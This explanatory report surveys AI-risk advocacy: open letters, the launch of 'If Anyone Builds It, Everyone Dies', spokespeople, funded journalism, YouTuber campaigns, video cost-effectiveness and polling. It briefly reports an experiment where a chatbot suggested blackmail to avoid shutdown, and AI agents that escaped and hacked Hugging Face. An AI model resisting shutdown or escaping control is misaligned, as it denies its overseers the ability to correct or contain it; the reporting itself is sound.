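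| Early signatories | Elon Musk, Yoshua Bengio, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak | Heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind | Five Nobel laureates, Steve Bannon, Susan Rice |
| Later count | More than 30,000 | Hundreds of researchers and executives | More than 50,000 within weeks |
| Coverage | Went viral | Worldwide, and politicians still cite it | A broad range of news outlets |
| What followed | No leading company paused | Governments took up the subject, with few binding rules | A bill in Congress, not yet law |

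The March 2023 letter asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Anyone could check whether they had complied, and within six months the demand had plainly failed, since none of the leading laboratories had stopped. Musk's signature brought publicity but soon became an embarrassment. Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) notes that he went on to found a competing AI company, xAI. He did so in July 2023, within those same six months. According to TIME's *Dan Hendrycks*, xAI's safety adviser was Hendrycks, the founder of CAIS.

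The idea of slowing down returned in September 2026, when the company leaders Amodei, Altman and Musk backed it and President Trump dismissed their warnings, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81*. The 2023 letter had asked these same leaders to stop. David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, told CBS News in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* that China would race ahead if American companies paused.

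The May 2023 statement contained no specific demands, so company heads could sign it and carry on building AI, and people who doubted its central claim could sign it too. Bruce Schneier, a well-known computer security expert, signed and then wrote on his blog two days later that he did not think AI posed a risk of human extinction. He took the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war to mean that AI was a danger worth taking seriously without panic.

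The statement lasted partly because a single sentence is easy to repeat. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, read it out in her annual speech that September, and Sanders cited it at the 2026 panel, complaining that there had still been "no serious discussion" of the threat in the Senate. A Senate subcommittee held a hearing on rogue AI that autumn, three years after the statement, but it took AI agents hacking Hugging Face and Coxon's resignation to bring that about.

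FLI's October 2025 text was nearly as short as the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) statement, but it included a policy demand, as the 2023 letter had. CAIS called the signatories of FLI's text the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. The accompanying poll found that about two in three US adults thought nobody should create superintelligence at least until it was proven safe and controllable. The poll is better evidence of public opinion than the signatures, since signatories choose themselves, though it is easy to agree that something dangerous should wait until it is safe.

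Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, objected that the statement didn't detail how a ban would work and that doing so would be very hard. Scott Alexander and others replied that a statement of consensus gives people a reason to work out the details. Events have partly supported Alexander. FLI reused the demand in the Pro-Human Declaration five months later, and by September 2026 Sanders had introduced a bill with an enforcement agency. Ball's objection still applies because neither the statement nor the Declaration settles how a ban would work.

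### Launching a book

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, appeared in American bookshops on 16 September 2025. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which did mainly technical research until about 2022 and then turned to warning the public. They argue that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods, everyone will die. The launch followed about 18 months of mostly unseen preparation, according to MIRI's *"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" release day!*, and involved a publicist and a web development team as well as the publisher, Little, Brown.

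MIRI concentrated first on advance orders. Bestseller lists count these together with first-week sales, so copies ordered from May onwards can all count in September. According to MIRI's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, MIRI held an online talk with Soares and the popular blogger Tim Urban for people who had ordered early, and planned a second event with both authors. Supporters also gave advice. *Consider Preordering If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* explained that American orders count most and that the lists can penalise bulk orders of more than about 50 copies, and asked people to buy only copies that somebody would read.

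MIRI's chief executive then announced endorsements for the book in Bourgon (2025), *New Endorsements for "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, and the discussion below the post describes how MIRI got them. Staff mostly chose people whose support would be useful, without knowing whether they would like the book. The endorsers included a retired three-star general, a former White House official for arms control, the geneticist George Church and Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US central bank. Bernanke's endorsement came through a personal connection. A supporter got an advance copy to the family of a childhood friend whose father was an economist, and a recommendation reached Bernanke.

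One reader objected that endorsements like these are filtered evidence, because a publicist can approach many people and print only the flattering replies. MIRI's side answered that it had sent out fairly few copies and had few negative reactions, but conceded that some people who disliked the book might not have replied. The endorsements are weak evidence that the argument is right, but better evidence that respectable people are willing to be associated with such a blunt title, which matters to a television producer choosing guests. One skeptic doubted even that they showed much about this willingness, and guessed that the same people would have endorsed the book in 2021.

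Within a few days the authors had appeared on programmes across a wide political range, including CNN, ABC News and Bannon's War Room. The New York Times profiled Yudkowsky, and The Atlantic published an edited extract from the second chapter. Interviews with the columnist Ezra Klein and the podcaster Sam Harris reached other audiences. In an appeal to donors, MIRI (2025) said the authors' appearances had received millions of views in total.

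*IABIED is on the NYT bestseller list* reported that the book reached seventh place on The New York Times' combined print and e-book nonfiction list and eighth in hardcover. These are weekly rankings without sales figures, and one commenter noticed that the book had few reviews on Amazon. MIRI said that producing and promoting the book had cost far more than it earned. Despite the publicity, a fundraiser that December brought in just over $1.8 million of its $6 million target.

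Reviews were sharply divided. The New Yorker included the book in a list of the year's best, while MIRI acknowledged that some journalists had dismissed it. Adam Becker, a science writer, attacked it in The Atlantic, the magazine that had printed the extract. *触媒としての人工知能* (yomoyomo, 2026), a Japanese technology column, summarises Becker's argument that superintelligence is a vague concept, that the authors treat brains and AI as too alike, and that an AI that grabs power and resources resembles a Silicon Valley billionaire more than any known machine. The Japanese publisher had sent yomoyomo a proof although the columnist was an obvious sceptic. This led to a long article that repeated the hostile reviews but also conceded that the authors' reasoning described a real possibility.

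Some of the criticism came from closer to the AI safety movement. Clara Collier, reviewing the book in Asterisk, a magazine with many readers in effective altruism, granted that it was more accessible than the authors' earlier writing but found it less coherent. A comment under *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* quotes the review at length.

The title was a deliberate bet on plain language, which people worried about AI have long argued over. According to Alexander in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, moderates believe that cautious language keeps universities, industry and government listening, while MIRI believes the public is tired of it and might respond to a plain case. Each side believes what it says and also thinks its own message is better public relations.

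The best evidence for MIRI's bet comes from Congress. Representative Brad Sherman held the book up in the chamber in January 2026, according to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026). More significantly, Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* that the book persuaded Representative Greg Casar that AI could cause human extinction. Soares used to struggle to get meetings with lawmakers, but when he went to see one representative in the autumn of 2026, about six came in to ask how much time was left. They came because of the summer's hacking and Coxon's resignation, but by then Soares was a known author they could ask.

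There is less evidence of an effect on the general public. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety, told reporters in spring 2026 that people ranked existential risk lowest among their worries about AI, below lost jobs and damage to relationships. MIRI said in December 2025 that it still needed someone to measure which arguments and formats worked. It also planned to write less new material and help others use what it already had.

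Other authors are using much the same method. Garrison Lovely's *Obsolete*, about the race to replace human workers, came out in October 2026, with adapted extracts in The Guardian and The Nation. Retailers sold out of their first stock, according to Lovely's newsletter, also called Obsolete. The launch also directed readers to a national walkout that month by Irreplaceable, a non-profit with Lovely on its board. This was a more definite next step than MIRI had given its readers, whom it had mainly asked to talk about its book.

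### Choosing and preparing speakers

Most viewers can't judge a technical argument about AI, so they judge the person making it. Campaigns usually choose scientists to make claims about what AI might do. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research underlies modern AI, has put the odds of AI wiping out humanity at 10% to 20%. The four academics on Sanders's panel agreed that such warnings were not overstated. Two of them, Zeng Yi and Xue Lan, work in China, and including them was useful because opponents of a slowdown often say that only Americans would hold back.

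Former employees can describe what happens inside the companies. Mowshowitz reports that current staff seldom discuss extinction in public, because of cultural pressure and sometimes because they lack permission, which leaves people who have resigned to discuss it. Jeffrey Ladish left Anthropic's security team in 2022 and founded Palisade Research, which studies how AI can escape human control. Ladish later decided that the field had plenty of such research but too few people to explain it, and has since appeared in a widely viewed video with Sanders and in the trailer for a documentary.

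Bereaved parents talk about something that has already happened, so they can make their case without forecasts or technical vocabulary. Megan Garcia's account of her son's death after long exchanges with a chatbot can move a legislator who has never heard of superintelligence. It directly supports laws on how companies design chatbots for children, but it is much weaker support for a ban on superintelligence. A campaign that uses one parent's loss to argue for both should openly explain the extra step in the argument for a ban.

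Clergy add little to the technical case but speak to people who trust them on other matters. In the discussion of MIRI's endorsements, one supporter wanted the Pope to read the book. The supporter's aim was for Catholics to see AI risk as a concern of their own church instead of something odd from the nerdier parts of the internet, not to prove the argument.

Even good speakers need practice, because specialists forget how few people share their vocabulary. Ladish told the Berkeley audience to drop "recursive self-improvement" (AI that builds better AI) and "mesa-optimizers" (systems that develop their own goals during training). He had practised on strangers in bars, airports and taxis, introducing himself as an AI researcher and telling them, "I think we might all die." They usually wanted to hear more. This opening may work less well on television, where a speaker can't watch the listener's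 face and a producer may broadcast only the first sentence.

### Two appointments at the Center for AI Safety

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) tried two very different people as its public voice. In 2025 it hired John Sherman, a Peabody Award-winning journalist whose podcast on AI risk had gained more than 150,000 YouTube subscribers in 18 months. He was to be national spokesperson and run a campaign of video advertisements, podcasts and local events to make AI risk something families discuss at home. His language was as blunt as MIRI's. In CAIS's *John Sherman Joins CAIS as Director of Public Engagement*, he described human extinction as "your family and everyone you know and love, slaughtered".

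According to *dirk's quick takes*, a forum post that relies on a post by the podcaster Liron Shapira, CAIS fired Sherman for saying that members of the public would try to destroy AI laboratories if they understood the danger. The evidence for the reason is second-hand, but the departure is better documented. CAIS was advertising for a head of public engagement by spring 2026, and Sherman was raising money for his own non-profit, GuardRailNow, to make podcasts and videos about AI risk.

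Forum users disagreed about whether CAIS had been right. Some thought it had given in to a pressure campaign over a prediction that was not a call to violence, and pointed out that Sherman's style was already known when CAIS hired him. Others replied that a spokesperson's audience includes people who are unwell or already inclined to violence. A third group thought somebody should say such things, but perhaps not someone at an organisation that needs allies to pass laws.

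On 10 April 2026 somebody threw a petrol bomb at Altman's house, which made the worry about listeners seem less theoretical. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who had written online about existential risk. Transformer reported that he had also posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server, and that PauseAI condemned the attack. OpenAI's head of global affairs blamed the rhetoric of "doomers". The attack has no known connection with Sherman, but it showed how quickly opponents can use one person's violence to discredit everyone who speaks for a movement.

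In June 2026 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) appointed Rochelle Nadhiri to run its media relations and public messaging, and to turn research into stories for people outside the field (Center for AI Safety, 2026). She had run communications at the share-trading company Robinhood and managed a $50 million research fund at Meta. CAIS also created the Frontier Security Institute, led by a Navy veteran, to communicate with people in national security.

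Despite Nadhiri's corporate background, CAIS was not cautious. It published the MisAnthropic Statement on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. It is unclear how far this was her decision. The statement attacked a company's conduct, which is easier to defend on television than a prediction that crowds will storm laboratories.

### Paying for journalism

Donors can also pay for reporting itself. The best-known organisation that does this is the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a non-profit. Its fellowship trains and pays journalists, mostly early in their careers, and places them in established newsrooms. The fellows gain experience and published work, and the newsrooms get AI reporters they might not otherwise be able to afford. The center also funds particular reporting projects and publishes Transformer.

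The objection is that some of the money comes from donors who think AI could be catastrophic, including Coefficient Giving, which also funds campaign groups. Such donors can affect the news without intervening in individual articles. If they pay for more reporters on AI, newspapers will run more stories about AI, and a fellow who hopes for another grant may guess which stories the funder would like. Industry supporters made a broader version of this charge in September 2026. Johnston, replying in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (2026), traced much of the charge to industry insiders and political groups but agreed that well-funded groups were trying hard to draw public attention to AI risk.

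Tarbell responds by giving donors no say over stories, leaving the host newsroom's editors to assign and edit the fellows' work, and naming its major funders. These safeguards protect individual articles from interference fairly well. Transformer's record is some evidence of this, since it traced Humans First to CAIS even though CAIS and Transformer share a funder. But editorial rules can't remove the influence funders have through choosing which subject to pay for.

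AI companies also have financial ties to the press. The Philadelphia Inquirer's article on the safety movement discloses The Washington Post's content partnership with OpenAI in the same paragraph that reports an OpenAI executive's attack on "doomers". Placing the disclosure there lets readers judge for themselves, and philanthropically funded reporting could do the same. Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, which works on fairness and accountability, objects to the money on both sides. She told the newspaper that it has polarised the field and made policymakers less attentive to AI's current effects on civil rights.

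## Working with online creators and entertainers

Unlike newspaper reporters, creators on YouTube, TikTok or Instagram mostly decide for themselves what to publish. People who have watched a creator for years may also trust them more than an organisation they have never heard of.

### Why campaigns want creators

Donors had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on persuading elite institutions, but this didn't build a public audience. The videos on ControlAI's own YouTube channel drew just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and early 2026, The Philadelphia Inquirer reports. One video that ControlAI paid another creator to make drew 1.6 million, and an episode that it sponsored on Hank Green's science show SciShow drew 1.8 million.

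Viewers also give a creator far more time than they give a headline. Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI risk on the YouTube channel Species, argues that advertising prices show how much this time matters. In a comment on *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"* (Abramovitch and Chen, 2025), he estimated that long videos earn $3 to $10 per thousand views from YouTube's advertisements, and that short clips earn 10 to 100 times less. Advertisers pay more where viewers are more likely to act, and Spartz doubts that people who make only short clips could get their followers to join a protest.

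Campaigns also hope to reach younger people, but whether they do depends on the channel. Robert Miles, the best-known YouTuber on AI safety, found much of his audience through Computerphile, a computing channel popular with young people interested in science. Michaël Trazzi, the DeepMind hunger striker, posts interview clips about AI on TikTok, but 61% of his viewers there are over 35.

Creators can also bring in people the movement rarely reaches. Janet Oganah, who was born in Kenya, posts on TikTok about AI and jobs. Her audience is about 70% women and is spread across Britain, the US, East Africa and the African diaspora.

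### From briefings to sponsored videos

The least demanding arrangement is a briefing, where researchers suggest topics and creators decide whether to use them. Fellowships require more commitment. The Frame Fellowship in Berkeley supported about a dozen experienced creators for eight weeks, including former climate campaigners and one creator who had recently switched from BookTok, the part of TikTok devoted to books. In return, 60% of their posts had to concern AI's impact on society. Posts about workplace automation counted, so a fellow could meet the quota without mentioning extinction. Mox's *A fellowship for AI safety video creators* proposed a longer programme that would pay twenty people to work full-time for three months.

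Grants pay for a project or a channel. By spring 2026, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) had funded 30 projects through a scheme it started in 2025, whose application form lists a planned budget of $100,000 a month. Rational Animations, which makes animated explainers, is one of the most expensive channels. It told Abramovitch that it had received about $4.4 million in grants. At least $2.8 million of that came from Open Philanthropy.

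In a sponsorship, a campaign pays for all or part of a video on a channel that already has viewers. Spartz estimates, with a wide margin of error, that a video with a million views could earn its maker $30,000 to $70,000. The sponsor reaches a large audience immediately but has to accept the creator's own views. Green, for instance, took ControlAI's sponsorship while leaning towards thinking it "silly" that AI would kill everyone.

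An organisation that wants full control can run its own channel. 80,000 Hours, a careers advice non-profit, runs one called AI in Context. Its first major video cost about $126,000, more than half of it for staff time. The risk is that few people will watch, as with ControlAI's 8,000 views, because a new channel starts with no subscribers.

### Team Human

On 3 October 2026, 25 days after Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, a group of YouTubers launched Team Human, a campaign for an international slowdown of AI. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, more than 60 creators lead the campaign, including the engineer Mark Rober, the animated science channel Kurzgesagt and the entertainer Rebecca Zamolo. Diario TI's *Team Human reúne a creadores de YouTube para pedir límites* (2026) names the founders as Mario Joos, Oliver Gilpin and Spartz.

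Supporters sign a two-sentence statement: "AI is moving faster than our ability to control it ..."

The campaign's web page, Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, adds a plan for governments to track the specialised chips used for frontier AI as they track nuclear material. Governments could also restrict how and when companies build new systems. The US, China and other major countries would slow down together, and a watchdog modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would verify this. The page also endorses FLI's call for a conditional prohibition on superintelligence.

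Diario TI points out that a slowdown and that kind of prohibition are different demands. People who sign the statement endorse only the slowdown, not chip tracking, a ban or any particular speed. A legislator could therefore welcome their signatures and still vote against most of the plan.

The creators' own reasons vary even more. Joseph's Machines, a channel with 7.7 million subscribers, signed because of the hacking by escaped AI models in July. Lindsay Nikole signed to protect the environment and was also worried about critical thinking and creativity. Jenny Hoyos wanted to fight misinformation. As with joint letters, the demand was short enough for them to sign together despite these differences.

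The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) supports the campaign and has promised to deliver the signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels in the autumn. The form asks for a postcode so that each signature can also go to the signer's own representative, which could make the signatures more useful than a worldwide total. In a press release on 8 October, CAIS gave no number of signatures and said the delivery was still to come. There is no public evidence yet that it has taken place.

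### What 300 million subscriptions means

Team Human says its creators have more than 300 million subscribers in total. This figure adds up the channels' subscriptions, so it counts many viewers more than once. Rober's channel has 83.1 million, more than a quarter of the total, and the five largest channels account for over half.

The table below illustrates how quickly the number could shrink. Only the first figure comes from the campaign, and the rest are invented.

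| Step | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Subscriptions | The campaign's figure | 300 million |
| Different people | Each follows two of the channels on average | 150 million |
| People who see a video about the campaign | 10% | 15 million |
| People still watching when the creator asks them to sign | One in three | 5 million |
| People who sign | 1% | 50,000 |

Fifty thousand signatures would still be a good result for a petition, but many might come from countries whose lawmakers CAIS does not plan to approach. Some viewers are probably also too young to vote.

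Not every creator who signs makes a video about it, and for those who do, much of the audience depends on YouTube's recommendations. In 2026 YouTube's software mistook a hand-made Kurzgesagt film about superpredators for low-quality AI output and stopped recommending it. Bug's *YouTubeov udar na AI slop donio kolateralne žrtve* reports that the film became the channel's weakest performer in about ten years, even though the channel has more than 25 million subscribers. By contrast, one of Spartz's videos reached 10 million views on a channel with a little over 300,000 subscribers.

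### What a dollar buys

Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen tried in September 2025 to compare AI safety videos by cost. Their unit is the quality-adjusted viewer minute, a minute of watching multiplied by three weights:

Quality-adjusted viewer minutes = views × video length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm

- **Qa, quality of audience:** 1 for a person chosen at random from the whole world, and more for someone with greater influence or better placed to work on the problem.
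- **Qf, fidelity of message:** how well a video gets an important idea across, compared with the average video by Robert Miles, which counts as 1.
- **Qm, alignment of message:** from 1, for exactly the message the funder wants to send, to −1, for its opposite.

They divided the result by costs, which included the value of unpaid work, and subtracted income from advertisements and sponsors. For creators who sent no data, they assumed viewers watched a third of each video.

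Good channels produced roughly 150 to 300 adjusted minutes of viewing per dollar. Abramovitch calculated that paying people the average world wage to watch would buy 10 minutes per dollar, and that a Super Bowl advertisement would buy about 8, or 24 if American viewers were given a higher weight. The comparison somewhat favors the channels, because most of their minutes are weighted for quality and the 10 minutes are not. The best results came from channels that earned their own money and from well-produced videos of 5 to 30 minutes.

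The channels' ranking depends on the measure. One commenter ranked ten of them without the quality weights, first by views per dollar and then by a combination of views and viewing time. The table shows six of the ten.

| Channel | Cost in the study | Views per dollar | Rank by views | Rank by views and time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michaël Trazzi's TikTok | $24,000 | 217 | 1 | 5 |
| AI in Context | $126,000 | 36 | 2 | 1 |
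| Species (Drew Spartz) | $200,000 | 35 | 3 | 2 |
| Cognitive Revolution, a podcast | $750,000, less $500,000 revenue | 23 | 5 | 4 |
| Robert Miles | $1 million | 7 | 7 | 8 |
| Rational Animations | $4.4 million | 5 | 9 | 9 |

The choice of weights can affect the result more than the viewing data does. Trazzi objected that the study had undercounted his TikTok viewing time by a factor of ten, and gave a corrected figure of 4.15 million minutes. At the $26,000 that Abramovitch considered the true cost, that is 160 minutes per dollar before weighting. Abramovitch's overall weight of about 0.1 reduces this to 16, while Trazzi's weight of 1 leaves it at 160.

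Miles's channel shows how much the cost and viewing figures matter too. The study's estimate of 31.6 million viewer minutes for $1 million gives 31.6 minutes per dollar, which an overall weight of 12 raises to 379. Miles replied that his channel had 46.4 million viewer minutes, that his videos for Computerphile added an estimated 97.3 million, and that his grants came to only about $300,000.

| Viewer minutes | Cost | Weight | Adjusted minutes per dollar |
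|---|---|---|---|
| 31.6 million | $1 million | 12 | 379 |
| 31.6 million | $1 million | 4 | 126 |
| 143.7 million | $1 million | 12 | 1,724 |
| 143.7 million | $300,000 | 12 | 5,747 |

The last result is about 15 times the first, but it is too generous because the calculation leaves out the cost of Miles's own time and includes the whole audience of Computerphile, a channel that somebody else built. The third row is fairer on cost but also includes Computerphile's whole audience.

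The weight of 12 for Miles's audience is hard to defend precisely. Abramovitch asked about 50 people, nearly all at Mox's premises or a social evening in San Francisco, to name AI safety YouTubers, and found that Miles always came up first. Three people said they worked in the field because of his videos. Trazzi replied that people name Miles because he was the first, and that this doesn't make his viewers three times as valuable as those of Rational Animations, whose audience got a weight of 4.

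Viewer minutes are also only a means to an end. In 2025 the YouTuber Siliconversations made a video with ControlAI that urged viewers to email their representatives, and its 80,000 views led to about 2,000 emails. Trazzi reports that a ControlAI collaboration with the much larger Rational Animations produced far fewer emails. The first video was entirely about sending the email, while the second mainly explained the risk. A campaign that wants to pressure legislators should probably count emails, while one that wants to attract new researchers may have to wait years to find out what a video achieved.

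The Existential Risk Observatory, which mainly uses newspapers, surveys people before and after they see its material. It says an average of 22% came to regard AI as an existential risk and still did later. These surveys are closer to measuring what campaigners want to know, but the group was assessing its own work.

Abramovitch and Chen were not neutral either. In the version of *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?* on the funding platform Manifund's site, Chen writes that videos are among Manifund's most popular projects and that it may fund more of them. Mox used a similar estimate, about 120 viewer minutes per dollar, in its fellowship proposal to argue for spending on creators. The study supports the modest conclusion that a few channels hold attention cheaply, and Abramovitch himself advised against large shifts in funding based on it.

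### Musicians, actors and films

CAIS also partnered with HiiiWAV, an Oakland organisation that supports musicians working with technology, on a songwriting contest about life with AI that offered $25,000 in prizes. The finalists' songs were performed live in Oakland on 3 October, the day Team Human began. Sasha Allen won the $15,000 first prize for "The Bluebirds", a folk song about what people and nature lose when machines make art. Only the third-placed song, by Maya Love Coppola, was about building something nobody can control. Musicians seem to find it easier to write about losing their own work than about losing control of AI.

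From 6 to 8 October, CAIS and an organisation called With Good Neighbors held a private retreat in Los Angeles for actors, creators, donors and entertainment executives. The organisers described participants committing money and building infrastructure, but did not announce any film, programme or sum.

Hollywood's largest campaign on AI instead opposes companies training AI on creative work without permission or payment. In January 2026 more than 700 actors, musicians, writers and others, including Scarlett Johansson and Cate Blanchett, backed the campaign, "Stealing Isn't Innovation", according to PetaPixel's *Hollywood Stars and Visual Artists Kickstart Anti-AI Campaign* (2026). The Human Artistry Campaign, which organised it, includes the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Directors Guild and the record industry's trade body, as Black Enterprise's *Jennifer Hudson, The Roots, Jimmy Jam Among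 800 Hollywood Creatives* reports.

The campaign's supporters want AI companies to license creative work and let artists opt out. A company could meet these demands and build superintelligence just as fast. The campaign warns that unlicensed copying threatens America's AI superiority, an argument that is hard to reconcile with calls for a slowdown. Some supporters have also joined safety campaigns, as SAG-AFTRA did with the Pro-Human Declaration, but a good licensing deal might satisfy the others. Disney had already agreed in December 2025 to let OpenAI use some of its characters.

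Films can reach large audiences, though the available figures need careful reading. The trailer for *The AI Doc*, a documentary about the threat from advanced AI, had 5.8 million YouTube views by spring 2026, but trailer views don't measure how many people watched the film. *Writing Doom*, a 27-minute drama about superintelligence by Suzy Shepherd, had about 507,000 views by September 2025 and won a $20,000 prize from FLI. On FLI's own channel, three films about killer robots and nuclear war drew about 12 million of 17 million views, while its podcast drew roughly one million. Fiction and short dramatic films therefore seem to reach much larger audiences than interviews, even when the same organisation publishes both.

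### Payment and disclosure

Critics of paid creators worry that viewers will mistake a campaign's message for a friend's honest opinion. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, blames the public's dislike of AI on what he calls a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Many academic and industry experts reject claims that AI poses an imminent danger to humanity, and viewers who trust a science channel may not realise that such claims are disputed.

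The US Federal Trade Commission expects creators to clearly disclose paid product endorsements, and YouTube requires them to declare paid promotions. The commission's guidance is less clear about what creators must do when a charity pays for a message about public policy. Team Human states that no creator received money for signing, but acknowledges that CAIS separately sponsors videos on AI safety, which creators must label. The same creator could therefore sign without pay and also make a sponsored video.

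Sponsorship labels work best for a single sponsored video and are less useful for grants and fellowships, which can influence months of a creator's work. A creator who has agreed to devote 60% of their posts to AI should tell viewers about the agreement, even if nobody dictated what the posts say.

Green responded to the criticism by saying that he wants to show viewers a range of opinions. He pointed to unsponsored interviews with critics of AI hype, Senator Bernie Sanders, and a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. This is a good defence for a presenter who covers many subjects and openly disagrees with the sponsor. It is weaker for channels devoted to AI risk, whose makers usually believe what they say but have other reasons to exaggerate.

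Spartz described one such reason at the Berkeley event. A video about an Anthropic experiment, in which a chatbot suggested it could use blackmail to avoid shutdown, did badly at first. Spartz found a detail deeper in the paper that justified replacing "blackmail" with "murder" in the title, and the video then reached 10 million views. No sponsor had to ask for the change, and a disclosure label would not have told viewers that the paper described an experiment rather than an attack.

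Industry groups pay creators as well, and their audiences have the same interest in knowing who paid.

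## Testing messages and buying advertising

Before paying to show a video to millions of people, a campaign can run a message test to measure whether the video changes viewers' minds. View counts measure only how many people watched it.

### How a message test works

Researchers divide participants into groups at random. Each group reads a text or watches a video, except for a control group, which sees nothing or something unrelated. Everyone then answers the same questions, such as whether they would support a law requiring safety tests for AI models. Because the groups are random, they should otherwise be alike, so a large enough difference in their answers almost certainly comes from the message.

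A careful researcher surveys the same people again some weeks later, because persuasion often fades. Measuring behaviour, such as whether people email a legislator, also helps, because ticking a box on a survey takes almost no effort.

Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed people before and after a Harvard event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book Soares co-wrote. Among the 89 who answered both surveys, newcomers to the subject changed their estimates of the risk most. This is some evidence that a blunt message can persuade. But the audience had chosen to come, and without a control group it is hard to know how much of the change the event caused, because answers can drift when people are asked the same question twice.

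Detecting a small effect requires a very large sample. Suppose half the control group supports a law, and a video raises support to 52% in the group that sees it. Two random groups will differ slightly even if the video does nothing. The typical size of this chance difference, called the standard error, is about √(0.5 ÷ n), where n is the number of people in each group. Researchers usually treat a difference as real only if it is at least 1.96 times the standard error.

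| People in each group | Standard error | Smallest difference that counts | Chance of detecting a true two-point shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 3.2 points | 6.2 points | 9% |
| 1,000 | 2.2 points | 4.4 points | 14% |
| 4,800 | 1.0 point | 2.0 points | 50% |
| 9,800 | 0.7 points | 1.4 points | 80% |

Researchers normally want at least an 80% chance of detecting an effect, so a test for a two-point effect needs about 19,600 people. Comparing five videos with one control group would take nearly 59,000, and more if some drop out before the follow-up. A two-point effect can still matter, since it represents 80,000 people in a state with four million voters. But few campaign groups can afford such a test. Many rely on opinion polls or ranking exercises, which need fewer people but can't show that a message changed anyone's mind.

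### Seismic's ranking of AI worries

In spring 2026, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported the Seismic Foundation's finding that the public ranks existential risk last among its worries about AI. That finding fits the results of a message test that Seismic ran in October 2025. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) describes the test, in which 1,063 Americans judged 18 messages, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling.

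Messages about jobs did best, and those about children also did well. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had modest appeal, and those about inequality and mental health did worse. Messages about existential risk came last overall, but fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

Making people choose between messages is useful, because on an ordinary rating scale they tend to call everything important. But the exercise measured only which messages people preferred. It had no control group, so it could not show which messages, if any, change people's minds. Seismic's own focus groups gave a reason to doubt the winning message, because participants cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the worry with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

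People can rank loss of control low and still worry about it. Trippenbach and colleagues cite several polls, including Seismic's, in which around 60% were concerned about losing control of AI. In Seismic's survey of five countries in June 2025, 60% worried about AI's effect on relationships and 57% about jobs. When people were asked about each issue separately, about as many seem to have worried about loss of control as about relationships or jobs.

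### Polls since September 2026

Seismic did this research before AI agents hacked Hugging Face and before Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Pollsters who asked about extinction after these events found plenty of concern, but how much they found depended heavily on the question.

Politico's pollsters asked in mid-September how great the risk was of AI destroying humanity, according to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026). Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked in late September whether people were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. An October poll for ABC News and The Washington Post asked which risks were high, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

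The Existential Risk Observatory uses a stricter test, which asks people to list three events that could cause human extinction within a century and does not mention AI. *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports that the share who named AI rose from 7% in December 2022 to 15% in April 2024 and 24% in the latest survey. The sample was only 300 people and the method is rough, according to the post, but the rise is too large to be due to chance alone.

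| What people had to say | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Very or somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival | 73% | Quinnipiac |
| At least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity | 63% | The Blaze |
| Very concerned that AI could threaten human survival | 38% | Quinnipiac |
| A significant risk or near certainty that AI will destroy humanity | 37% | The Blaze |
| A high risk of human extinction | 33% | The Pulse of NH |
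| AI named unprompted as a likely cause of extinction | 24% | Existential Risk Observatory |

A campaigner who says that three-quarters of Americans fear extinction is using the survey question that produces the highest figure. About a third of Americans give answers that suggest serious worry.

Extinction also still ranks below other dangers. In the ABC and Washington Post poll, 73% saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computers, 65% that it would eliminate many jobs, 62% that people would lose the ability to make their own decisions without it, and 54% that it would increase inequality. Seismic's finding is therefore only partly out of date. Many people now tell pollsters that they take extinction seriously, but it remains at the bottom of the list. Some of the concern may also fade, because the September polls were taken during heavy news coverage. The Straits Times' *Three in four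 Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that 69% of Americans had followed the news of AI companies calling for a slowdown.

Results on other themes are also less simple than the rankings suggest:

- **Jobs:** People worry more about jobs in general than about their own. Saad (2026), in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, reports that 27% of workers feared technology could make their job obsolete, up seven points in a year.
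- **Children:** In a December 2025 poll, Tech Oversight's *National Tracking Poll* (2026), 63% of registered voters agreed that AI would expose young people to harmful content online. Slightly more, 69%, agreed that it would reduce job opportunities.
- **Human control:** About eight in ten adults told the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre, that keeping AI under human control should be a highly important government aim, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). Nearly the same share wanted protection for workers.
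- **Misuse:** More Americans fear people using AI to do harm (52%) than AI agents acting on their own (33%), Quinnipiac found.
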